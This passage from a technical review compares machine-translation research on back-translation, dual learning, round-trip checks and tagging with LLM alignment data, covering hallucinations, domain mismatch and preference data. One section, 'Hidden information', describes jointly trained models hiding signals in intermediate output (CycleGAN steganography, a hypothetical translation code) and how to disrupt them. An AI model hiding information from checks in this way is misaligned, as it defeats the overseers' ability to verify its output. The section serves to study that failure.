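| 12 million pairs | French to English | 27.5 → 29.8 | 45.1 → 54.7 |

Dual learning improved translation. With the smaller dataset, it raised the English-to-French score by 3.4 points, compared with 0.3 for ordinary back-translation. But the round-trip score rose by 20.7 points, about six times as much. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a round trip has one right answer while a sentence has many good translations. Even so, the models seem to have improved much more at recovering sentences from each other's translations than at translating.

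The researchers' own example of the improvement illustrates the difference. The English source says that the majority of a company's growth will come from its "liquefied natural gas schemes". Before dual learning, the French version began with *La plus grande partie*, which came back as "Most of the growth". Afterwards it began with *La majorité*, which came back as "The majority of growth". That is closer to the original wording, but *La plus grande partie* was just as accurate. The translation of "schemes" also changed from *systèmes* to *régimes*, which suits pension schemes but not industrial projects. The second model translated *régimes* back as "systems", so the round trip hid the mistake.

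Researchers still use round trips to train translation models. *Dual Learning* (2020) proves that the method beats separately trained translators under certain assumptions, and reports improvements even when the reconstruction is far from perfect. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for how many of the original sentence's character sequences reappear in the reconstruction. A round trip evidently provides useful information, but it can't establish that the intermediate translation is right.

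### Shared errors

A short argument shows why. Let $f$ translate from English to French and $g$ from French to English, both perfectly, so that $g(f(x))=x$. Now let $\pi$ be any reversible change to French text, such as swapping *lundi* (Monday) and *mardi* (Tuesday). Build a faulty pair of translators, $f'=\pi\circ f$ and $g'=g\circ\pi^{-1}$. Then

$$g'(f'(x))=g\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(f(x)))\big)=g(f(x))=x.$$

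The faulty pair returns every sentence perfectly, although its French has the wrong day throughout. A French language model wouldn't detect the problem either, because sentences about Tuesday are as natural as sentences about Monday. Only outside evidence about what the words mean, such as parallel data, can distinguish the faulty pair from the correct one, which is why the real sentence pairs at the start of dual learning matter so much.

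Real systems make such errors. In *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005), a free online system translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as the meaningless *melharuco para o tat*, taking "tit" to be a bird and leaving "tat" in English. Translating back reversed both mistakes and returned "tit for tat". Conversely, a bad round trip does not prove that the first translation was bad. Another phrase became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

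Somers then checked whether these errors average out over longer texts. He sent four texts of about 100 sentences through five online systems and compared each system's BLEU score for the first translation with its score for the round trip. The correlation was −0.04. With another measure of word overlap it was 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful. The worst translations often had misleadingly high round-trip scores, because a system that fails to analyse a sentence translates it word for word, which is easy to reverse.

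Those systems predate neural translation, and Somers had no human ratings. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) attributes part of the failure to BLEU, which penalises a round trip that returns a good paraphrase, and finds the method usable when a model compares meanings instead of words. Comparing meanings reduces false alarms, but it can't help with "tit for tat", where the original and the round-trip output are identical.

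### Hidden information

Two models that train together can also pass information through the middle text in a form that people don't notice. The clearest case is an image system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, studied in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017). Its training penalised any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction.

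The reconstructions were suspiciously good. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof, and the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction even though the map showed only plain grey there. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint pattern in areas that had looked empty. Changing the map's pixels by about 1% spoiled the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail.

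This happened because a map contains less information than a photograph. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden details is not enough to reconstruct the original photograph exactly. Training required exact reconstruction anyway, so the first network learned to hide the missing details in the map where the second could find them. The second network also became more sensitive to faint signals as training continued.

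German has a formal and an informal word for "you" and English has one, so an English translation usually loses the difference. Two models trained together could preserve it by using "do not" for formal German and "don't" for informal. Each English sentence would be correct, but the round trip would succeed for a reason unrelated to translation quality. Text has less room than an image for such codes. Xia and colleagues do not report looking for them, so their contribution to the 20.7-point gain is unknown. Paraphrasing the middle text before translating it back should disrupt a code, much as JPEG compression did. Freezing the second model would also prevent the two from developing a code together, although they could still share errors.

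### Questions and answers

In translation, the source contains everything the output should express, but a useful answer to a question adds information that the question doesn't contain. Two problems that look alike in translation are therefore distinct in alignment data. An instruction may not fit its response, as when Li and colleagues' pipeline paired a request for advice with a company's sales text, or the response may fit the instruction perfectly but be false.

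A round-trip check can detect that an answer doesn't fit its question, but not that the answer is false. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A second model that sees only the answer will easily recover the question, because the answer repeats its words. The correct sentence, "The capital of Australia is Canberra," would do no better on this check, and the single word "Canberra" would probably do worse.

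A round-trip check that starts from the answer is no safer, because it measures how well a text agrees with the model. Suppose a model infers a question from "The capital of Australia is Canberra", answers it afresh, and compares the two answers. They match if the model's new answer is also Canberra. A model that consistently answers Sydney will reject the true statement and accept "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

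*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* uses both kinds. It divides raw text into questions and answers by counting any paragraph with a question mark as a question. One model writes answers to the questions, and a second learns to recover the questions from those answers. The second model then writes questions for the remaining paragraphs, and the first learns to recover the paragraphs. An optional filter repeats the round trip at the end, compares each original text with its reconstruction, and removes roughly the worst 5%.

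The table shows the average scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on several tests after training on the resulting data. Medical questions have their own tests, so their row isn't comparable with the others.

| Source of the raw text | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca–GPT4 instructions | 53.24 | 54.17 |
| Dolly instructions | 51.07 | 51.00 |
| Medical questions | 63.0 | 63.6 |
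| OpenAssistant conversations | 51.72 | 51.98 |
| WikiHow articles | 50.62 | 51.07 |

The filter's improvements are small, and on Dolly the average fell slightly, although the paper describes the improvements as consistent. Removing 5% of the data was unlikely to have a large effect. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rate the answers' relevance to the questions from 0 to 10, and the unfiltered data scored between 8.75 and 9.96. They did not measure how many of the answers were true, even for the medical questions.

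High relevance doesn't guarantee good training data either. On Dolly, data from instruction backtranslation scored above 9 for relevance, but the models trained on it averaged between 45.6 and 48.0, compared with 47.1 before any training. The generated instructions fitted their answers but were too generic to teach the varied tasks in the original dataset.

### Training on facts that a model does not know

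Several experiments suggest that even true answers in training data can cause hallucinations if they contain facts that are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted simple factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S model knew the answer. They asked each question 170 times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

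The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. While it had not yet learned them, they did little harm. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion, as a simple formula describes well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Learning an unknown example therefore lowers accuracy about as much as learning a known one raises it. The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. All the training answers were correct, so false data can't explain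 the decline.

Stopping early prevented most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half of the training facts were unknown, the ordinary model was right on 43.0% of test questions and wrong on 57.0%. The model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly.

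This experiment used one model and very short answers, but later work found similar results with other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In their main experiment, accuracy on other facts the model had known fell from 93% to 78%, but it stayed at about 96% when they left out the unknown facts.

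They also tested Alpaca, an instruction dataset with responses written by an OpenAI model. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model judged the win rate.

| Training method | Win rate | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
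| Updating only the attention layers | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the win rate by almost 12 points but lowered factual accuracy by 2.5 points. Accuracy rose at first but ended 7.4 points below the best that any method reached. A developer who watched only the win rate would have missed this drop, as with BLEU in the translation experiment. Self-distillation avoids the drop by penalizing predictions that move too far from those of an earlier, frozen copy of the model. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between words, mostly stops the model from learning new facts.

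### Why new facts do harm

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of fact it didn't know, such as where places are, also lowered its accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. They infer that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for, whatever the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts instead overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. When the names looked like real cities, such as "Bergadena", the model forgot more real places as the number of new facts grew, losing 39 points of accuracy at a million. It lost at most 4 points when the names were random codes, although it learned just as many facts. If the model were learning to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. However, the test covered only questions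 the model could originally answer, so it can't rule out that the model also learned to guess on questions it never could answer, which is the kind of hallucination that users of an assistant are likely to meet.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the concentration of new facts within one type matters more than their overall amount. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. When every training example about one attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, and the model also did worse on real facts from Wikidata. Even a small number of new examples did serious harm if training included no familiar ones of the same kind. The model's attention to the person's name in the question had weakened. Adding a few known facts near the end of training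 reversed much of the harm.

These results complicate the usual advice to make synthetic data more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment that compared training responses a model wrote unaided with responses it wrote after looking up relevant documents. Models trained on the responses written with documents were less factual, probably because the documents contained facts that were new to them. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's responses may have the same effect. Responses that a model writes for its own training contain fewer unfamiliar facts, but they repeat the falsehoods it has already learned.

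Fine-tuning isn't a good way to teach the new facts either. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced things with uncommon names.

### Tests and proof checkers

Programs and formal proofs avoid much of this problem because a developer can check the output itself. A test runs a program on an input and compares the result with the right answer. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of its logic. Neither check relies on a language model's judgment or on a second model's ability to reconstruct the question. If two models make the same mistake about sorting, a test can still detect that the resulting program returns a list in the wrong order.

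This protection works only when the right answers come from somewhere other than the model. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes a method for programming problems that have no tests. The model writes many solutions, the developer runs them all, and the most common result for each test input becomes the expected answer. Each preference pair then consists of a preferred solution that matches the expected answer on every test and a rejected one that fails at least one test. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but if 60% of the solutions share one misreading of the problem, the vote will nearly always choose the wrong answer, and generating more solutions makes this more likely.

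Real tests can also pass a wrong program if none of them covers the case it gets wrong. A proof checker verifies the proof of the formal statement, but that statement may not match the original question. Asking a model to translate the formal statement back into English would be another round-trip check, with the same weakness.

The warning about invented content applies in part to alignment data that models write themselves. Mismatched pairs occur in both fields, and in both the headline score can stay stable or rise despite the damage. But translation research offers little guidance about false or unfamiliar claims in answers, because a faithful translation doesn't need to add facts. For alignment data, round-trip checks can only test whether an instruction and a response belong together. To find out whether the response is true, a developer needs evidence from outside the models.

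## Domain mismatch between generated data and real use

Generated data can be fluent and accurate and still cover the wrong subjects. Researchers call this domain mismatch. A domain is, loosely, a topic, a genre or a kind of request. In translation, the choice of method can cause the mismatch, because newspapers in different languages cover different events. Bogoychev and Sennrich note that French news includes local stories such as elections in Quebec, while the English news in WMT tests is mostly American or international. A French-to-English system that uses back-translation trains on text from English newspapers and adapts to their subjects, whereas one that uses forward translation trains on text from French newspapers, which is closer to what its users want to translate.

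### Separating topic from translationese

Topic and style are hard to tell apart because text translated from English has both a translated style and the subjects of English news. Bogoychev and Sennrich tried to separate them by training one language model on English news and another on French news machine-translated into English. They then measured both models' perplexity on four kinds of English text. Lower perplexity means the text was more familiar to the model.

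| Test text | Topics | Style | Model trained on English news | Model trained on machine-translated French news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | English | Native | 101.90 | 118.71 |
| English news that people translated into French and a machine translated back | English | Translated | 98.01 | 99.71 |
| French news, translated by machine | French | Translated | 102.28 | 94.43 |
| French news, translated by people | French | Translated | 113.99 | 111.90 |

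The round-trip text in the second row has English topics and a translated style. If only topic mattered, the model trained on English news should have the lower perplexity there, by as wide a margin as on ordinary English news, and if only style mattered, it should have the higher one. The two perplexities are nearly equal, which suggests that both effects matter and roughly cancel out.

The French half of the experiment is a reason for caution. On French text that people had translated from English, the model trained on native French had a lower perplexity (113.98) than the model trained on machine translations of English news (117.97), even though the machine translations matched the text in both topic and style. The machine translations were randomly sampled and contain some odd sentences, which may have handicapped any model trained on them. If the English model had the same handicap,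 style matters more than the near tie suggests.

Bogoychev and Sennrich also tested whether a translation model can identify a text's original language. They trained a French-to-English model on synthetic pairs from both methods and had it begin each translation with a label for the original language. The label was right for 83% of the training data and 69% of the test sentences. People had translated the test sentences, so the model can't have relied only on the noise in machine translations. However, it strongly favoured the native label, which it gave to 89.4% of the native French but also to 51% of the translated French. The result shows that the two kinds of text differ, but not whether the model distinguished them by topic or style.

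### Choosing text that matches the test

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* measures more directly how much subject matter affects translation quality. The researchers started with 640,000 English–German pairs and added one of three datasets: the rest of their real pairs, the same pairs with machine-written English, or back-translated German news. The real pairs came mostly from the European Parliament and general web pages. The table shows the gain in BLEU from each addition, on a news test and on a test that resembles the real pairs.

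| Added data | News test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | about +2.7 | +4.0 |
| Same German text, machine-written English | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| German news, machine-written English | +2.6 | +1.2 |

On the mixed test, replacing the human English with machine English lowered the score by 1.3 points, and then replacing the German text with news lowered it by another 1.5. The subject matter therefore affected the score about as much as whether a person or a machine wrote the source. On the news test, training on back-translated news worked almost as well as training on real pairs about other subjects.

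### When the two languages discuss different things

A developer can't always find target-language text that matches what users translate. Users of a Nepali-to-English system want to translate what people write in Nepali, but back-translation starts from English text, which is mostly about other places and events. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* that even a perfect backward model would produce training pairs on the wrong subjects from this text.

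They measured this mismatch by comparing texts first written in the target language, $T$, with human translations into that language of texts first written in the source language, $S$. They represented each text by its topics and calculated

$$\text{score}=\frac{s^{ST}+s^{TS}}{s^{SS}+s^{TT}},$$

where $s^{AB}$ is the average similarity between texts in set $A$ and texts in set $B$. A score of 1 means that the two sets cover the same topics, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Posts from a social media platform scored 0.81 for German and English, 0.64 for Nepali and English, and 0.61 for Japanese and English. Translationese probably has little effect on these scores. A classifier that used only topics could tell native sentences from double translations of the same sentences just 52% of the time.

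Shen and colleagues then varied the mismatch in a French-to-English experiment. The test sentences and the French text always came from the European Parliament, while the English text ranged from parliamentary speeches to film subtitles. Back-translation usually worked better than self-training, a repeated form of forward translation, but its advantage shrank as the share of subtitles grew. When the English text was all subtitles, self-training worked better, and back-translation needed about three times as much text to match it. Adding the subtitles was still better than leaving them out.

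Results for two real language pairs were similar. For Nepali to English, back-translation raised the BLEU score from 20.4 to 22.3 and self-training raised it to 22.1. For English to Burmese, back-translation raised it from 28.1 to 30.0 and self-training raised it to 31.9. Self-training also had more data in the Burmese comparison, with 5 million English sentences against 100,000 Burmese ones. Combining the methods worked best for both pairs.

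BLEU may exaggerate the advantage of self-training. All these tests used sentences originally written in the source language, with translations as references, and professional translators have preferred back-translation on such sentences even where BLEU did not. That bias can't easily explain why back-translation became less useful as the subtitles increased, because the test sentences and references stayed the same.

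### Hallucination outside the training domain

Domain mismatch can also make hallucinations common when they would otherwise be rare. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical text. Its BLEU score was 61.5 on medical text but averaged 11.7 on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

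One of the researchers rated 100 translations from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. About 35% of the translations outside medicine were hallucinations, compared with 2% of the medical ones. An older statistical system hallucinated in only 4% of translations outside medicine, although its output was less fluent. A neural system trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on the four non-medical ones, so text difficulty explains only part of the failure. *Progressive Translation* (2023) also found that hallucinations were more pronounced outside the training domain.

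Retraining the system on its own translations of the medical sentences reduced hallucinations only from 35% to 33%. This is a form of forward translation, but it adds no text on new subjects. Training the system to reconstruct the source from its translation reduced hallucinations to 29%.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trace part of the problem to exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own words, which may be wrong. On unfamiliar text, their medical translation system gave a correct translation clearly more probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally likely, so a system that had started a stock medical sentence could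 easily continue it.

To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich continued training on the model's own output, using a method called minimum risk training. For each source sentence $x$, the model samples a set $S(x)$ of four translations. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde{y}\in S(x)}\tilde{P}(\tilde{y}\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y},y),$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability, rescaled to sum to 1 over the samples, and $\Delta$ is one minus a sentence-level BLEU score between 0 and 1. Samples close to the human translation $y$ become more likely and the others less likely. This lowered hallucinations outside medicine from 33% to 26% in their better system and from 35% to 29% in the other. The medical scores hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on familiar text would have seen no benefit.

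Pretraining exposes a large language model to text on most subjects, so a gap in its alignment data is unlikely to cause failures this extreme. The gap is more likely to affect how the model responds to unfamiliar kinds of requests.

### Web text as assistant answers

Instruction backtranslation has a domain mismatch because its responses come from web pages, while an assistant's users want answers. Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two collections of text are. Two sets of 10,000 answers from the same chat model scored 0.960. The model's answers and the original web pages scored 0.034, although both were supposed to respond to the same instructions. Pages that the model had rewritten as answers scored 0.340, so rewriting closed part of the gap. MAUVE doesn't separate content from style, and a low score alone doesn't show that the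 web text was worse.

Li and colleagues explain their training results in these terms. Their 3,200 initial human-written examples match the assistant's domain, while the web text adds variety. Training on even their best-rated web pairs alone did no better than training on more human examples alone, but combining the two did much better than using only the human examples. Their quality filter also moved the data closer to the assistant's domain. The generated instructions averaged 352 characters before filtering and 115 after, compared with 148 for the human ones.

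Web text can work better when the developer starts from real requests. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned about 18 million real queries into templates by replacing specific details with blanks. They matched the templates to web documents, filled in the blanks, and took the answers from the same documents. At least 80% of each answer had to be quoted from the document. Small models trained from scratch on this data won 63.6% of comparisons against models trained on the same amount of ordinary web text, and 76.1% against models trained on another set of synthetic questions and answers.

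The comparison suggests that excerpts from web pages are useful when they fit a request that somebody might make. But the source of the questions wasn't the only difference, since a judge model filtered the pairs and the competing questions often made sense only alongside their documents. The comparison also involved pre-training and included no dataset of answers that a model had written freely, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that models write better answers for fine-tuning.

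### Prompts that miss what users ask

Prompts written by a model can fail to match real use because they cover too little or are spread too evenly. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) shows the second problem in document search. A model wrote questions about pages throughout a collection, while real users mostly needed the same few pages. Returning the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on real queries but only 0.233 on synthetic ones.

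This kind of mismatch can lead a developer to build the wrong system. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), having a language model expand each query improved search by 32.9 points on one set of synthetic queries but by 14.2 points on real ones. Judging by the synthetic queries, more than 90% of searches needed this extra step, but only 27.8% of real searches did. Both studies tested search systems, so they show how generated requests differ from real ones but not how training on generated requests affects a model.

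Measuring the variety of generated prompts is therefore a poor substitute for comparing them with real ones. *Magpie* (2024) reports that its model-written prompts cover a wider range of topics than three other synthetic datasets. The wider coverage is useful, but a comparison with other synthetic data doesn't show whether the prompts resemble what users ask. Knowing the topic isn't enough either. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* gave its simulators the goals of real users, but they still behaved very differently from those users.

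A set of synthetic prompts can easily miss rare requests by chance. Suppose one real message in 100,000 asks for a particular kind of help, and a model writes such requests a tenth as often. A set of 100,000 synthetic prompts then has about a 90% chance of containing none. A service that receives 100 million messages a day would get 1,000 of these requests in that time.

Developers often remove harmful requests on purpose. Patel and colleagues ran a moderation filter over their real queries before making templates. This keeps harmful text out of the training data, but it also removes examples the model could use to learn when to refuse. A chat model trained to avoid harmful content may also write few harmful requests when it plays the user, though this is a plausible guess. Li and colleagues did not deliberately include any such examples and tested their model on 30 sensitive prompts. It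 tended to answer cautiously or refuse, which is mildly reassuring, but 30 prompts are too few to show how it would handle the range of harmful requests that real users make.

*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) tries to make generated prompts more realistic by having a model invent, for each web document, a user with a reason to need the information and then write that user's request. But the method discards low-scoring instructions, which tend to be unclear or ambiguous, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each topic. Real users often write unclear requests, so the filter may bring back some of the mismatch that the invented users were meant to remove.

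### Prompts translated from English

Prompts translated from English still reflect the interests of English speakers. A Nepali version of a question about American taxes may be fluent but of little use to people in Nepal. Shen and colleagues describe this mismatch. Their scores suggest it will be worse for Nepali or Japanese than for German, although they measured social media posts rather than prompts.

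The best evidence from instruction data is Chen and colleagues' round-trip experiment, in which content from English speakers lowered scores on a Chinese knowledge test at least roughly as much as translation defects did. If a language has little native data, translated prompts may still be better than none, just as the film subtitles helped to translate parliamentary speeches.

### On-policy and off-policy preference data

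Preference data with realistic prompts can still be mismatched, because the responses may come from the wrong model. Preference data is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained (called the policy in reinforcement learning) wrote the responses, and off-policy if another model or a much earlier version did. The preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model is off-policy, since two Qwen models wrote all the responses.

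The effect is easiest to see in the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training directly changes the probabilities of only the two responses in the pair. If the model would never have written either, any change in what it does write must come from generalisation.

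Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a subtly wrong one the other half. An off-policy pair compares an excellent answer with gibberish that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing. Training could lower that chance to one in a billion and leave everything else almost unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.41, but users would still get the wrong answer half the time. An on-policy pair would probably include the subtly wrong answer, so training on it would make that answer less likely.

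Off-policy data can contain better answers than the model can write. If every response the model samples has the same mistake, comparing them can't reveal the right answer. On-policy data also goes out of date as the model changes. Generating new responses during reinforcement learning solves only part of this problem, because the reward model that scores them may have learned from an earlier version's responses, which creates another domain mismatch.

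Minimum risk training is the closest precedent in translation, because it trains the current model on its own samples. It reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26%, which suggests that on-policy responses can help. This is indirect evidence for preference data, since Wang and Sennrich also changed the training objective and scored the samples against human translations. The remaining 26% also shows that on-policy responses can't make up for missing prompts, since the model had trained on its own output only for medical sentences.

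Domain mismatch is also a problem for alignment data. Web pages differ sharply from an assistant's answers and make poor responses without filtering or rewriting, and model-written prompts differ from real ones even when the model knows the user's goal. The evidence on translated prompts is thinner, and the harm from missing rare or dangerous requests is mostly inferred. In machine translation, the remedy for severe mismatch is to start from real inputs and let the machine write the outputs. Having a model answer real users' prompts reduces mismatch in alignment data in the same way, but having it invent the prompts too tends to cause mismatch.

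## Tagging synthetic data

Synthetic data would do less harm if a model could distinguish it from other data during training and learn its flaws separately. In translation, adding one token to each machine-written sentence provides much of this protection. Researchers discovered this after finding, unexpectedly, that back-translation worked better when they corrupted the machine-written sentences.

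### Why noise improved back-translation

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* trained English-to-German systems on 5.2 million real sentence pairs and 24 million back-translated sentences, varying only the method of producing the synthetic English. The table gives average BLEU over five test years. The perplexities come from a separate sample, and higher values mean less predictable text.

| Synthetic English | BLEU | Perplexity |
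|---|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 31.00 | 75 (human text) |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with added noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

The researchers added noise by deleting about a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler, and moving words by up to three positions. The sentence about fairness became "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not BLANK based on the political debate". Models trained on sentences like this scored 1.65 points higher than models trained on the clean versions.

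Sampled and noisy sentences are more varied and harder to fit, which the researchers thought made them more instructive. Beam search produces very regular sentences, and a system soon has little left to learn from them. After five passes through the data, the system's perplexity on the beam-search pairs had fallen below 2.

This explanation works better for sampling than for noise. Sampling produces a wider range of English, but deleting and shuffling words doesn't show the system anything new about how people write.

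### Noise as a label

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, proposed that noise in the synthetic sources acts as a label for synthetic data. Back-translated pairs contain good German, but a system trained on them also learns the habits of machine translation, such as translating word for word. If the synthetic sources are visibly scrambled, the system can confine those habits to scrambled input. Any other reliable label should then work as well as noise. To test this, they put a reserved token at the start of every synthetic source and left the real pairs unmarked.

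The table shows their English-to-German results with 24 million back-translations, averaged over six test years.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 |
| Real pairs and back-translations | 33.12 |
| Same, with noise on the back-translations | 34.70 |
| Same, with a tag on the back-translations | 34.83 |
| Same, with noise and a tag on the back-translations | 34.52 |
| Same, with noise on all the sources | 32.07 |
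| Same, with noise on all the sources and a tag on the back-translations | 33.53 |
| Back-translations only | 31.20 |
| Back-translations only, with noise | 30.28 |

Tagging worked as well as adding noise, and using both brought no further gain. If noise also helped by adding variety, the combination should have beaten the tag alone. When Caswell and colleagues added noise to the real sources too, noise no longer distinguished the synthetic pairs, and its advantage disappeared. Adding a tag then recovered 1.5 points, about as much as noise had gained when only the synthetic sources had it. When there were no real pairs to distinguish from synthetic ones, noise lowered the score by 0.9 points.

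They also checked how much information noise destroys. A system trained on real pairs with noise added to every source sentence had no well-formed English in its training data, yet it scored 25.6 on the 2017 test, compared with 28.1 without noise. As a label, noise therefore does fairly little harm when data is plentiful, but more when data is scarce. For English to Romanian, with 0.6 million real pairs, noise lowered the back-translation score from 32.6 to 32.0, while a tag raised it to 33.0.

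The effect was largest for English to French. With 41 million real pairs, ordinary back-translation lowered the score from 32.8 to 29.2. Adding noise to the synthetic data raised the score to 33.8, and tagging it raised the score to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each system only once and did not tune them, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the tagged data's advantage of almost 5 points over untagged data is too large to dismiss.

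This is strong evidence that noise works as a label. It doesn't settle why sampling works, because Caswell and colleagues did not test sampled back-translations with and without tags. Sampled sentences are also easy to recognise as synthetic, but they could help by adding variety too.

### How a tag separates two kinds of data

An idealised model shows what a tag can do. Suppose that the same source sentence $x$ occurs in real and synthetic pairs. Without a label, a model that fits the data perfectly learns a blend of the two:

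$$p^*(y\mid x)=w(x)\,p_{\text{real}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-w(x)\big)\,p_{\text{syn}}(y\mid x),$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of real pairs among the examples with that source. With a tag on the synthetic pairs, the model can learn $p_{\text{syn}}$ for tagged input and $p_{\text{real}}$ for untagged input.

But a perfect separation would make the synthetic data useless, since nothing learned from it would affect how the model translates untagged sentences. Tagging works because the network uses the same parameters for both kinds of input. German vocabulary and grammar learned from tagged pairs carry over to untagged ones, while some of the flaws learned from tagged pairs appear only when the tag is present. Because the separation is incomplete, other flaws may carry over too.

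Caswell and colleagues looked for these habits by adding the tag to ordinary test sentences. The system still translated, but its average score fell from 33.24 to 30.30. It turned "As the Reverend Martin Luther King Jr. said fifty years ago:" into German that began *Wie sagte der Reverend*, which reads like the start of a question. The share of sentences it left in English rose from 1.2% to 2.7%. The share of output words that also appeared in the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated data, which the tag had evidently made the system imitate.

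Marie and colleagues found that tags almost entirely prevented the BLEU losses that back-translation caused on original text. When trained with all the real sentence pairs, the tagged system beat the untagged one on original text in all 32 comparisons, and it scored from 1.0 points below to 1.5 points above a system without back-translations. On the 2014 English-to-French test, back-translation lowered the score by 12.1 points without tags and raised it by 1.5 with them. When they also tagged the test input, scores on original text fell by 2.0 to 11.1 points, while scores on translationese rose in six of eight cases.

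Like the losses that tagging corrects, these results are measured in BLEU, which rewards literal output when the reference is a translation. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the system returning to the literal style of its real pairs and losing some fluency. Scores on translated sources, which mostly have natural references, are consistent with this. On test sets from 2014 onwards, tagging reduced back-translation's gain on these sources in three of the four translation directions. For English to French in 2014, the gain fell from 6.1 BLEU points to 3.0. Neither team collected human ratings, so we can't tell how much of the recovery is a real improvement.

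Tags also have limits. They made little overall difference when Marie and colleagues used only 200,000 real pairs. When the researchers used all the real pairs and up to 150 million back-translations, tags reduced the damage but did not bring scores back to the level of systems that used fewer back-translations.

### Separating data by order

A developer can also separate the two kinds of data by using them at different times. Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Garba (2019), in *Tag-less Back-Translation*, trained systems first on synthetic pairs and then on real pairs alone. They compared this with the usual mixtures, using three times as many synthetic pairs as real ones.

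| Training | Vietnamese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 22.22 | 20.95 |
| Mixed, no tags | 25.28 | 25.87 |
| Mixed, with tags | 25.05 | 27.75 |
| Synthetic pairs, then real pairs | 26.83 | 28.83 |

The order in which a system trains on real and synthetic data matters. For Vietnamese, training on real pairs first and synthetic pairs second gave a score of 18.91, worse than using no synthetic data. The last stage of training seems to have the most influence on how a system behaves, so the best data should come last.

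This method beat tagging by more than a point in both languages, but the networks were small and each language had fewer than 160,000 real pairs. Tagging may be at a disadvantage with so little data, since Marie and colleagues also found that it didn't help much in that setting.

### Tags on forward translations

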